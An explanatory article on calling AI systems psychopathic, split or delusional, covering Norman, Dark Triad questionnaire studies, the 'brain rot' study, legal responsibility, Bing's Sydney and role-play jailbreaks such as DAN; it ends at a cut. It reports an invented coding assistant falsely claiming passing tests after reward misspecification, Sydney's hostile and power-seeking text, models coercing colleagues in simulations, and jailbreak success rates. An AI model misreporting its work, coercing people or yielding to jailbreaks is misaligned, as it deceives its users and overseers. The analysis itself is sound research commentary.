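# Describing AI as psychopathic, split or delusional: effects on safety research, media coverage and regulation

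## What it means to describe an AI in psychiatric terms

Psychopathology framing means describing an AI system's behaviour in the vocabulary of mental disorder. Journalists, researchers and public officials have called AI systems psychopathic, split, psychotic and delusional, mostly after a system produced hostile, false or dangerous text. Examples range from a 2018 headline about Norman, "the world's first psychopath AI", to a 2025 letter in which 42 US attorneys general objected to "delusional outputs". A psychiatric word usually implies something about what went wrong inside the system and what people should do about it. Whether the implication is right depends on how the system came to behave as it did, and therefore on how people build such systems.

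### How a language model is made

Most of these systems are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. They run on neural networks, which are made of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A network's behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules. Training gradually adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, until the outputs improve on some measure, so the behaviour depends heavily on which measure is chosen.

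In pre-training, developers train a network to predict what comes next in a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says this involves billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any text, including threats, lies and villains' speeches, because people have written many examples of each.

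Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting the weights until the assistant's replies read as they want. Sometimes they supply example answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, they instead score the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score, called the reward, can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on an additional, usually much smaller, set of examples. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if its developer publishes the weights.

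Even after training, an AI system can be misaligned, meaning that it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. In practice, "misalignment" mostly refers to aims or conduct that the developers did not intend and would reject. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards and make it produce what it was trained to refuse. Misalignment and jailbreaks can lead to the same alarming text, but with a jailbreak, much of the explanation is what the user typed, and a screenshot that omits the prompt hides this.

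### Personas

Predicting what people write requires some model of people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) illustrate this in *The Persona Selection Model* with a story that a base model completed. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue it sensibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. A persona is a character of this kind that the model has learned from text and whose speech and actions it can produce. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) criticizes researchers' loose use of the word and defines a persona more precisely as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who writes stiffly at work and casually to friends can still be one persona if their values stay the same.

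Marks and colleagues argue that the assistant a user talks to is itself a persona. Pre-training gives the network many personas, based on real people, fictional characters, and real and imaginary AIs. Post-training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant". This accounts for some otherwise puzzling behaviour. For example, OpenAI's o3 sometimes produced statements that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro. This is an ordinary thing for a human programmer to write, but o3 could not have done it.

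Experiments also suggest this. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters. The stories contained no direct evidence of what the Assistant is like, but the Assistant still picked up the characters' habits, such as talking about crows in response to a trigger. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Pushing the activity along such a direction strengthens the trait. Directions extracted early in pre-training still worked on the fully post-trained model, so post-training seems to strengthen or weaken existing traits more than it builds new ones.

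Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the persona account covers. They describe two opposed views. In one, the network is an alien agent that uses the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes. In the other, it is more like a simulation engine, with no purpose beyond producing probable behaviour. The difference matters for psychiatric labels because a label has to apply to something in particular. "Deceitful" may fairly describe a character in generated text, as it does Iago, without being true of whatever generates the text. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the character, but risky to attribute them to the network.

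### Psychopathy, split personality and delusion

Clinicians use psychiatric terms more narrowly than headline writers do. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines manipulation and callousness with impulsive, persistently antisocial behaviour. According to *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, the traits lie on a continuum. The condition differs from antisocial personality disorder, although the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, treats the two as synonyms. Many people who qualify for the antisocial diagnosis have few psychopathic traits. "Sociopathy" is not a formal diagnosis. *Traumatic brain injury, neurobiology of aggression and antisocial behavior* lists it as an informal term, and writers on AI use it interchangeably with psychopathy.

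Psychopathy is usually measured with psychologist Robert Hare's revised Psychopathy Checklist. An assessor interviews the person, reads their institutional files and scores 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (present to some degree) or 2 (clearly present), for a total between 0 and 40. Eighteen items fall under two broad factors, which *Rational, emotional, or both?* sets out as follows.

| Factor | Group | Items |
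|---|---|---|
| 1. Emotional detachment | Interpersonal | superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation |
| | Affective | lack of remorse, shallow affect, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility |
| 2. Antisocial conduct | Lifestyle | proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, parasitic lifestyle, lack of realistic long-term goals |
| | Antisocial | poor behavioural control, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, revocation of conditional release, criminal versatility |

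The other two, promiscuous sexual behaviour and many short marriages, appear in the full list that the legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025) reproduces in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*. Much of this presupposes a human biography, with events such as childhood misbehaviour or breaking parole, which a language model doesn't have. Comparisons with AI therefore tend to rely on Factor 1. Nerantzi makes this choice explicit by comparing AI with the subclinical psychopath, who scores high on Factor 1 but only slightly raised on Factor 2, and is cold and manipulative but steady enough to hold down a career.

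"Split personality" is the popular name for dissociative identity disorder, which clinicians called multiple personality disorder until 1994. *Unraveling the Layers* reports that it affects about 1.5% of people. Dissociation is a disruption of the normal unity of consciousness, memory and identity. People with the disorder have two or more distinct personality states, with a marked break in their sense of self and of control over their own actions. They also have repeated memory gaps that go beyond ordinary forgetting, according to *The Overlap of Dissociative Identity Disorder and Narcissistic Features in an Adolescent*. A chatbot that changes its tone halfway through a conversation shows only a change of voice, which actors also produce without having the disorder.

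The DSM defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in the face of contrary evidence. *The role of nicotinic cholinergic neurotransmission in delusional thinking* emphasises how a person holds the belief rather than whether it is false, and *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* adds that healthy people routinely believe things against the evidence. Delusions are a core symptom of psychotic disorders, which is why "psychotic" serves as a looser term of abuse for the same behaviour. A chatbot that states a falsehood but abandons it at the first correction shows little resemblance to delusion. Engineers call such an error a hallucination, another term borrowed from psychiatry. A chatbot that repeats the falsehood through ten corrections comes closer, at least from the outside, though whether it believes anything is a separate question.

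Even a well-chosen label can be mistaken for the cause of the behaviour it names. In *A Descriptive Diagnosis or a Causal Explanation?*, Kajanoja and Valtonen found that 16 of 30 health organisations' websites described depression as the cause of its own symptoms, which is like saying that a headache causes pain in the head.

### Metaphor, analogy and diagnosis

Writers can use the same psychiatric word to make quite different claims. As a metaphor, it makes a description more vivid. The headline "All AIs are psychopaths", one of several that Nerantzi collects, uses the word to sound menacing but doesn't specify which traits AIs and psychopaths share, so it is hard to say what would show it to be wrong.

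An analogy is specific enough to be wrong when its author states what carries over and what does not. Nerantzi holds that psychopaths and goal-directed AI systems both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and that both can choose effective means to their ends. Nerantzi also states that AI systems are not human and that there is not enough evidence to call them conscious. The two lack moral emotions for different reasons, since a psychopath is a sentient being who could in principle feel guilt but pathologically does not, whereas a system without sentience could not feel it at all. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), a manual of 32 AI disorders, similarly calls its scheme "unequivocally analogical, not literal".

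A literal diagnosis is a claim that the system has the disorder, so the system has to meet the clinical criteria. Diagnosing psychopathy would require an interview and a documented life history, and diagnosing dissociative identity disorder would require a subject with memories to lose. These criteria are demanding, and a writer who calls a system "psychopathic" without qualification may not be claiming that it meets them. People who quote a writer can also easily drop the qualifications, which can make a careful analogy look like a finding.

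### What a frame does

In the influential 1993 paper *Framing*, the political communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of something and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The selection favours a particular definition of the problem, a particular cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is the cold-war frame in American news, in which civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, their atheistic aggression was the moral wrong, and American support for the other side was the remedy. A frame need not include all four elements, and one sentence can include several.

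The information a frame leaves out may matter as much as the information it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 on average. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Support for the certain option fell to 22%.

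Entman thought that readers with firm views may resist a frame, and that finding a frame in a text does not prove it influenced anyone. But he also drew on the sociologist William Gamson's observation that once a term has caught on, a speaker who avoids it risks sounding ignorant or not being heard. Psychiatric terms are well suited to framing because they were made for diagnosis and treatment, and Entman uses both words to describe what frames do.

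Applied to a psychiatric label for an AI system, the account yields four questions:

- Who applied the label, and to what: the network, the character it produces, a single conversation or a whole product?
- What cause does the label imply?
- What was the cause, as far as the evidence shows?
- What did researchers, journalists or officials do as a result?

The question about evidence goes beyond Entman, who saw little hope of establishing which of several frames captures the public's real opinion, because the rival parties would first have to agree on which frame was most accurate. The causes of an AI's behavior are sometimes easier to establish, because developers keep training records and researchers can retrain a model with one element changed.

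### An invented example

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program and run its tests. The assistant replies that it has made the repair and that all the tests pass, but the log shows that it never ran them.

When a columnist calls an AI assistant a "pathological liar", the label describes the whole assistant and implies that it lies because of a lasting character trait. The assistant gets the blame, and the natural remedy is to withdraw it or distrust everything it produces. Clinically, the phrase supports very little, since pathological lying is one of 20 items on Hare's psychopathy checklist and contributes at most 2 of the 40 possible points.

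An engineer reads the same log and says that the model was "rewarded for looking finished". During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader read only the closing message of each task and scored it for completeness. A report of passing tests scored well whether or not the model had run any. When the model did run the tests and honestly reported failures, it scored badly. Training therefore made the confident report more likely. This is called goal misspecification, meaning that the objective the developers wrote down was a poor proxy for the one they intended. Under this description, the people who designed the grading are to blame, and the remedy is a grader that runs the tests itself.

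Either description could be wrong, and an experiment can help decide between them. The company could retrain the model from the same starting point with the stricter grader. If false reports drop from 30 in every 100 tasks to 2, the engineer's explanation gains support. If they stay near 30, the cause is something else. Perhaps the model learned in pre-training to imitate programmers' messages announcing that the tests pass, much as o3 talked about its laptop.

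The columnist's phrase also implies that the model will make false statements where no grader ever favoured them, such as in answers about train times, and this can be tested. If it does, the columnist has noticed something the engineer missed, because a bad reward may have left behind a broader disposition to mislead. The description "rewarded for looking finished" is also a frame, and it draws attention away from that possibility. But if the false reports are confined to unfinished tasks, and the company responds to the column by warning users but does not change the grader, the next model it trains will probably report passing tests that it never ran.

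## Norman and the "psychopath AI"

On April Fools' Day 2018, Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab launched Norman, an image-captioning program named after Norman Bates, the killer in Alfred Hitchcock's *Psycho*. On their project page, they call it the "world's first psychopath AI". The researchers coined the phrase themselves, and journalists in several countries then adopted it.

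### A captioning program and some inkblots

A captioning model writes a sentence about a picture. It learns from captions that people have written, so it tends to describe the sorts of things those captions mention. Norman's training captions came from a Reddit forum devoted to documenting death, which the team did not name because of its graphic content. The team used only the forum's captions and no photographs of real people dying, as ANZ Bluenotes pointed out. The BBC's *Are you scared yet?* reported that the software had been shown such images, and MIT News, the university's own news office, repeated the mistake when it summarised the BBC story.

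The team compared Norman with a standard captioning network trained on MSCOCO, a widely used collection of captioned everyday photographs, by giving both programs the same Rorschach inkblots. Fortune (2018) printed some of the results side by side. The standard network captioned one blot "a black and white photo of a small bird", while Norman's caption was "man gets pulled into dough machine". In another blot, the standard network saw a person holding an umbrella in the air, and Norman saw a man shot dead in front of his screaming wife.

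An inkblot has no correct caption, so neither program was making a mistake. Each produced the kind of caption that its training captions had made likely. Inkblots therefore dramatise the effect of training data well, but they are a poor test for psychopathy. The Media Lab page describes the Rorschach as a test for underlying thought disorders, and psychopaths do not typically have disordered thinking. Nor did anyone assess Norman on the traits in Hare's checklist.

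The researchers argue on their page that when people call an algorithm unfair, "the culprit is often not the algorithm itself, but the biased data". Rahwan (2018), in *Norman*, describes the project as taking this idea to the extreme to get the public talking about it. The comparison supports the claim that data can change behaviour drastically, but it cannot support Rahwan's stronger claim to the BBC that "Data matters more than the algorithm", because the team varied the data but not the algorithm. The team also chose about the worst captions it could find, whereas the biased systems that worry people usually get their biases by accident.

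### What the headlines described

Headlines mostly described Norman as a character, as in Live Science's *Meet 'Norman,' the Darkest, Most Disturbed AI the World Has Ever Seen*. The World Economic Forum's *Meet the world's ‘first psychopath AI’* (2018) said that AI had passed "a new landmark in its development: its first psychopath", and its picture caption said that "he" takes a very dim view of the world. A reader could easily conclude that AI research had advanced to the point where machines develop disturbed personalities.

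The articles were often better than their headlines. The Jakarta Post (2018) used a headline about AI that "goes psycho", but quoted the makers' explanation about biased data at length. Discover's *'Psychopath AI' Offers A Cautionary Tale for Technologists* said that the training made the difference, and the BBC also discussed court software that wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders. In Entman's terms, the headlines supplied a problem and a moral judgement, while the cause and the remedy came further down, where people who read only the headline would miss them.

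The experts in the BBC article proposed remedies that all followed from attributing Norman's behaviour to its training data. Rahwan wanted engineers to balance their data and wanted regular audits of AI systems, called "AI psychology" and comparable to audits in banking. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called for more oversight and transparency, partly because programmers might build in bad behaviour on purpose, as Norman's creators had harmlessly done.

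### Giving GPT-3 a personality test

In December 2022, the word "psychopath" appeared in the title of a research paper, "Is GPT-3 a Psychopath?". Li, Li and colleagues (2022) had given personality questionnaires to language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) cites the paper under that first title, and *MindShift* (2025) cites it under a later, softer one, "Does GPT-3 demonstrate psychopathy?". The current title, *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, doesn't mention psychopathy.

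The main questionnaire was the Short Dark Triad, which measures subclinical Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude), narcissism and psychopathy in people. It has nine statements for each trait, such as "People who mess with me always regret it", and the respondent rates each from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Because language models are sensitive to the order in which a prompt lists the options, Li and colleagues used all 120 possible orders and collected three answers for each. Each statement's score is therefore an average of 360 answers, and each trait's score is the average of its statements' scores. For the human comparison, they averaged the results of ten earlier studies with 7,863 participants.

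| Respondent | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 |
| Average person | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 |

GPT-3 scored 0.84 points above the average person on psychopathy, the result behind the original title. But all three of its scores on that test are close to 3, the middle of the scale, as are its scores on the five traits of a second personality test, which range from 2.93 to 3.30. A program that ignored the statements and always picked the first option would score exactly 3 when averaged over all 120 orders of the options. People score about 2 on psychopathy because they mostly reject the statements, so a respondent that hardly processes them will look more psychopathic than people do. This can't fully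 explain GPT-3's results, since it scored well below the midpoint on two well-being questionnaires, but it does make its psychopathy score weak evidence of callousness.

GPT-3 was also the only one of the five without any training as an assistant. Among OpenAI's models, the psychopathy score fell with each further round of training, and GPT-4 ended up below the human average. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which reports that every model scored above people. The other four models all scored higher than GPT-3 on Machiavellianism and narcissism, however. Li and colleagues suspect that such models behave well on the surface while keeping a tendency to deceive and flatter. Their examples can also be read as ordinary career advice. Llama-2-chat, for instance, slightly agreed that "Whatever it takes, you must get the important people on your side", and explained that support from important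 people can help to achieve a goal.

Li and colleagues then took 4,318 answers to the second personality test that counted as agreeable and emotionally stable, paired each with an opposite answer, and trained Llama-2-chat to prefer the first. Its psychopathy score dropped from 2.69 to 1.93. The team had trained the model on answers to one questionnaire and measured the improvement with another, but did not test whether it would also manipulate a vulnerable user less, which was their stated worry.

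A questionnaire score is informative about people because psychologists have checked it against how people behave. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* disputes that tests designed for humans can simply be applied to language models. Li and colleagues themselves wrote that "we do not claim LLMs have personalities", but not every later account kept this caveat. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) reports that GPT-3 and two other models had "high scores on all traits", and likens them to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the current version of the results, GPT-3's Machiavellianism and narcissism are close to the human average.

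### Psychopathy scores in the "brain rot" study

A questionnaire is more informative when researchers change a model's training and check whether the score changes. Xing, Hong and colleagues did this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (October 2025). "Brain rot" is slang for the mental dulling that people blame on trivial online content, and the team tested whether such content also harms language models.

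The researchers started with a million public Twitter posts and defined junk in two ways. By the engagement definition, posts shorter than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes were junk, and posts longer than 100 tokens with 500 or fewer were the control. For the content definition, GPT-4o-mini separated clickbait, conspiracy theories and similar posts from thoughtful ones. The researchers continued pre-training four small models on 1.22 million tokens of junk, control posts or mixtures of the two, then trained each model on the same 5,000 examples of following instructions. They measured personality with TRAIT, a multiple-choice test adapted from human inventories and scored from 0 to 100.

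These are the psychopathy scores for the engagement version:

| Model | Before | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 2.2 | 33.5 or 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The paper gives two figures for Llama3 after training on control posts. By either figure, between 43% and 51% of the rise in the model's score happened without any junk posts. Xing and colleagues included a control group because earlier work had found that even harmless further training can undo a model's safety training. Llama3 also became more likely to follow harmful instructions after training on the control posts. Its initial score of 2.2 may therefore have depended on post-training that almost any new text would have weakened.

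Junk produced a higher psychopathy score than control posts in all four models, but the size of the difference varied. For Qwen2.5 7B it was less than one point in 100, and Qwen3 4B had a far lower score after training on junk than it had at the start. Results from the content version are even less consistent. Llama3 scored 46.1 after pure junk, 9.3 when better posts replaced a fifth of the junk, and 23.5 on an even mixture.

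The results on reasoning are more consistent. On a set of difficult school science questions, Llama3 answered 74.9% correctly after training on control posts and 57.2% after training on junk, with mixtures of the two falling in between. It did worse mainly because it had begun to skip its working and jump to an answer, as one might expect after training on very short texts. The popular short posts were also angrier than the control posts and about three times as negative in tone, which Xing and colleagues consider a possible explanation for the personality scores but have not tested causally.

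Their own language encouraged a more medical reading. They called the skipped reasoning a "lesion", wrote of partial "healing", and recommended routine "cognitive health checks" for AI systems. This gave journalists less reason to be cautious, though the table suggests they should have been. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote in Fortune's *Just like humans, AI can get ‘brain rot’ from low-quality text* that brain rot "brought out an LLM's darkest traits", in a passage that named Llama3 and the Qwen models together. Gizmodo's *Clickbait Gives AI Models ‘Brain Rot,’ Researchers Find* correctly limited the claim to Llama3, which went from "nearly no signs of psychopathy to extremely high rates", but left out the control group. Techdirt's *Study* quoted that passage and added that the traits were only "a vague simulacrum" of human ones. The Center for Autonomy's *UT Austin Researchers Identify “Brain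 Rot” Effect in Large Language Models* (2025), a news item from one of the universities involved, reported the declines in reasoning and ethics but didn't mention psychopathy.

The practical recommendation in the study was to choose training data more carefully, which is what Norman's makers had wanted seven years earlier.

### "Sociopathic" as another word for misaligned

Some writers apply the vocabulary to AI in general. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a University of Southern California news page, describes an "alarming propensity for sociopathic behavior" and says the industry calls this "misalignment". The terms are not equivalent, because a model can be misaligned without being callous. For example, it might flatter users because people rated flattery highly, or refuse harmless requests.

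Crable also argues for the label, saying that AI agents may be sociopathic "by their very nature". In this argument, sociopaths feel little concern for other people's pain, while AI feels nothing at all, including the fear for itself that can hold a sociopath back. If AI is sociopathic by nature, teaching a chatbot to produce sympathetic replies will not help much, because human sociopaths learn to do that too.

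The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposes an unusual remedy for this lack of feeling, on which he has a US patent. He would give machines something like vulnerability, using internal variables that represent the system's own "health", which harmful actions would upset and good actions would stabilise. Norman's makers would have changed the dataset, but someone who thinks the trouble is missing feeling has to change the machine's design and will think better data only hides the problem.

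### Nerantzi's limited analogy

Nerantzi gives the most careful version of the argument based on an absence of feeling. It rests on the two shared properties described earlier, a lack of moral emotions and an intact ability to choose how to reach a goal.

Nerantzi draws on research suggesting that people behave well partly because of moral emotions, and that psychopaths show what happens without them. In studies by the psychologist James Blair and colleagues, psychopaths had trouble distinguishing moral wrongs, which hurt someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Asked why one shouldn't hit a child to make her cry, some knew the rule but treated it as etiquette, answering that hitting her is not socially acceptable. Psychopaths are also often good at working out what others feel (cognitive empathy) without sharing the feeling (affective empathy). On Nerantzi's account,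 software that detects a customer's anger and replies soothingly has cognitive empathy but not affective empathy.

The other half of the analogy comes from economics. *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested agent of economic theory, resembles a subclinical psychopath, and textbook AI agents resemble *homo economicus*. Such an agent treats whatever best achieves its goal as the right action. If its goal is to win at chess, it would consider blackmailing its opponent just as it would any other option. The analogy doesn't fit impulsive, erratic psychopaths, because impulsiveness gets in the way of achieving goals.

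This narrows the analogy on the AI side too. Nerantzi means systems that select actions to achieve a goal, as does Steven Byrnes in a later argument about "ruthless sociopath" AI. Norman had no goal for which it could have sacrificed anyone, so the best defence of the phrase "psychopath AI" doesn't cover its most famous example. Chatbots are a harder case because people disagree about how far a model that has learned to produce a character's words is pursuing any goal.

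### Criminal responsibility

Nerantzi is mainly interested in how the comparison affects the law. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over whether psychopaths are responsible for their crimes, and more recently over whether AI agents could be. Nerantzi sorts the positions in both debates into a denial thesis and an acceptance thesis.

Those who deny that psychopaths are responsible cite evidence about emotion. They argue that a responsible person must be able to respond to moral reasons, which takes feeling as well as knowledge. A psychopath can repeat that hurting people is wrong without grasping why it matters. Blaming someone exposes them to resentment and condemnation, which is unfair if they could not have understood. On this view, the insanity defence should cover emotional impairments as well as delusions.

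Those who accept that psychopaths are responsible doubt that the evidence shows so much. It isn't clear why the law should care whether someone can tell morality from convention, and there may be routes to moral understanding other than empathy. They add that the ability to reason about what to do is enough. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a person who cannot see why injuring you counts against an action is still taking the position that it doesn't count. That position is open to blame. Courts broadly side with this view: the insanity defence does not excuse psychopaths, who are, in the usual phrase, "bad, not mad". (How the word "psychopath" affects jurors is a separate matter.)

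Most scholars, by contrast, deny that an AI system could be morally or criminally responsible, because it lacks consciousness, sentience, autonomy and emotion, and because punishment is meaningless for something that cannot suffer. The few who disagree often point to corporations, which have no feelings either but can be convicted of crimes in some legal systems. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argue that the law could treat some AI systems as showing insufficient regard for protected interests, but doubt that punishing these systems would be worthwhile. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor hold that some systems, like subclinical psychopaths, reason well enough about means and ends to be held responsible.

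The prevailing views on machines and psychopaths look inconsistent. If a lack of moral emotions is a good reason to excuse a machine, it should also count in favour of a psychopath on trial. If the law is right to convict the psychopath anyway, that lack cannot by itself be the reason for not putting a machine on trial.

How much this proves depends on why someone excuses the machine. Someone who excuses it because it isn't conscious can still convict psychopaths, because they are conscious. Nerantzi accepts that such differences could justify different treatment, and that convicting psychopaths removes only one obstacle to convicting AI. Nerantzi also tries to extend the argument to suffering, citing a 2016 study in which psychopathic people tolerated more pain than others. This seems much weaker, because people with a high pain threshold can still suffer in prison, unlike a system without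 sentience. People are therefore inconsistent if they rely on moral emotions in one debate and dismiss them in the other, but they can avoid the inconsistency by relying on a different reason.

Nerantzi concludes that each thesis, held consistently, implies a view of what criminal law is for. Those who deny responsibility in both cases assume that a conviction should state the truth about who deserves blame, so they use neuroscience to look for properties inside the agent. Those who accept responsibility in both cases assume that the law exists to secure cooperation, so they look at how an agent behaves and whether a community treats it as answerable. On the second view, people could one day make AI systems criminally responsible by coming to treat them that way, regardless of what the systems feel, if anything.

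### What "lacks remorse" predicts

Nerantzi's analogy may be useful in legal theory even if it doesn't help engineers. It would help them only if describing a language model as lacking remorse let them predict something about it that they couldn't predict from knowing its training data.

If "psychopath AI" means a system that feels no guilt, then on Nerantzi's view the label fits all AI systems, so it can't explain why one behaves worse than another. Norman and the network that captioned small birds both lacked remorse. The same was true of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and of Llama3 before and after it was trained on the tweets. In each comparison, the training differed and the behaviour differed with it.

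The phrase can also describe a pattern of conduct, which does vary between models. In people, callousness tends to come with certain other traits, so finding one of them gives some reason to expect the rest. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tested whether the same holds for language models. They gave 318 people the Short Dark Triad and tests of empathy, moral choice, risk-taking and deception, then fine-tuned language models on questionnaire items that express dark traits. Training on as few as 36 items changed the models' behaviour on other tests in ways that closely resembled the human profiles.

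This is the best evidence in favour of the psychological vocabulary. Someone who knew only that a model had been trained on 36 questionnaire items might have expected it to agree with similar items and otherwise behave as before. Knowledge of callous people would have led to a better guess. The cause may still be data, though, since the pre-training text was written by and about people in whom these traits go together. A fine-tuned model could pick up the whole persona from a few of its opinions. In that case "psychopathic" is a convenient summary of a pattern in human writing, and is reliable only as far as the model has reproduced that pattern.

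The reproduction appears incomplete. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in which researchers amplified components of the model's internal activity associated with dark traits. The model became more exploitative and callous but could still tell what others feel, as one would expect of a psychopath. However, it did not become more deceptive. Hare's checklist puts lying and manipulation in the same group of traits, so anyone who relied on the label would have expected the model to lie more, and might have focused their tests on the wrong behavior.

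A missing capacity for guilt could still matter in a way that differences between models would not reveal. Perhaps no language model, however well trained, has anything to stop it from doing harm when that is the best way to reach its goal. *Dark Triad and Seven Deadly Sins* reports that groups of models working together in a simulated workplace formed coalitions, took credit for others' work and issued ultimatums, although nobody had told them to coerce anyone. A model that refused to coerce under a prompt stressing ethics went along with it under a different prompt. That could be a calculating agent behaving well only when it has to, but the paper's explanation is that the models reproduced office behaviour that their training data presents as normal.

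The two accounts predict different behavior in cases that researchers could construct. An amoral calculator should coerce its colleagues whenever it gains from doing so, including in settings where people rarely write about coercion, such as a choir or a village library. A model that imitates writing about workplaces should coerce colleagues in an office even when it gains nothing, but should rarely do so in a choir.

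## Bing's Sydney and the "split personality"

The phrase "split personality" describes an AI system as having two characters, whereas "psychopath" implies a single lasting one. A journalist used the phrase after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and had the internal code name Sydney, and only a limited group of testers could use it.

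### Two hours with Kevin Roose

On the evening of Valentine's Day, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times, talked to Bing's chatbot for two hours. In his column, which The Irish Times reprinted as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), he wrote that it had "a kind of split personality". He compared one persona, "Search Bing", to a cheerful but erratic reference librarian, and the other, Sydney, which emerged in long conversations on personal topics, to a "moody, manic-depressive teenager".

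The chatbot spoke of a second self only after Roose introduced the "shadow self", the psychiatrist Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide and repress, and pressed it to describe its own. It replied that if it had a shadow self, that self would be tired of its rules and would want to be free, powerful and alive. Asked about its darkest desires, it wrote about hacking computers and spreading propaganda. After about an hour it wrote, "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you", and then insisted for much of the next hour that Roose was unhappily married. When Roose finally asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice with links, then went back to the subject of love.

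Roose's column introduced the idea of a split personality near the top and suggested two ordinary explanations for the chatbot's replies near the end. The model might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or his own questions might have made unhinged replies more likely.

Other people had similar conversations. Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version had threatened a user in India named Gupta months before. When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot replied, "You are either delusional or paranoid." TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* described a chatbot that had "completely lost the plot" and gone through an existential crisis.

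### The five-turn limit

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, gave two reasons why the chatbot could go wrong in conversations of 15 or more questions. The model could become confused about which question it was answering, and it sometimes reflected the tone of the questions.

Both reasons depend on how such a chatbot works. The model's only record of a conversation is the text. Each time the user sends a message, the system gives the model hidden instructions from the developer, followed by the whole exchange so far, and the model continues that text. By the second hour of Roose's conversation, much of the text concerned dark desires and love, and only the beginning described a search assistant.

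Days later, Microsoft limited users to five turns (a question and a reply) per conversation and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation "so the model won't get confused". Microsoft expected this to affect few people, since most found their answers within five turns. It soon raised the conversation limit to six turns and planned to raise the daily limit to 100, according to My TechDecisions.

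In Entman's terms, Microsoft's remedy, a limit on conversation length, followed from its own definition of the problem as a confusing conversation rather than from the idea of a second personality. Clearing the conversation doesn't change the network, so any Sydney personality inside it would have remained. But the limit doesn't show that Microsoft was right, because short conversations would also have kept a hidden personality out of sight. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love, but that the conversation's length and range might have contributed. The limit also did little about tone, which a hostile or intimate user can set in the first message.

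### Jailbreaks as an alter ego let out

People soon described jailbreaks in the same way. In many jailbreaks, the user asks a model to play a character who ignores the model's rules. One of the best known produced a ChatGPT character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, records a Twitter thread from 21 February 2023 that called DAN ChatGPT's "shadow-self". *What is the Waluigi Effect?*, an AI safety explainer, describes a personality that a jailbreak might bring out as "unleashed".

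That word implies that the character already existed and was waiting behind the polite one. Experiments suggest that the request explains much more of the behavior than a hidden character does. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested jailbreaks of this kind on three models with public weights. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the attempts produced harmful answers, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the harmful questions without assigning a character, the models gave harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. The characters included a violent environmental extremist and a writer who wants to subjugate women, which are hard to see as one alter ego. The jailbreaks show that the models could still write such characters after safety training, and that the training did not reliably stop them from doing so.

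### Role play without an actor

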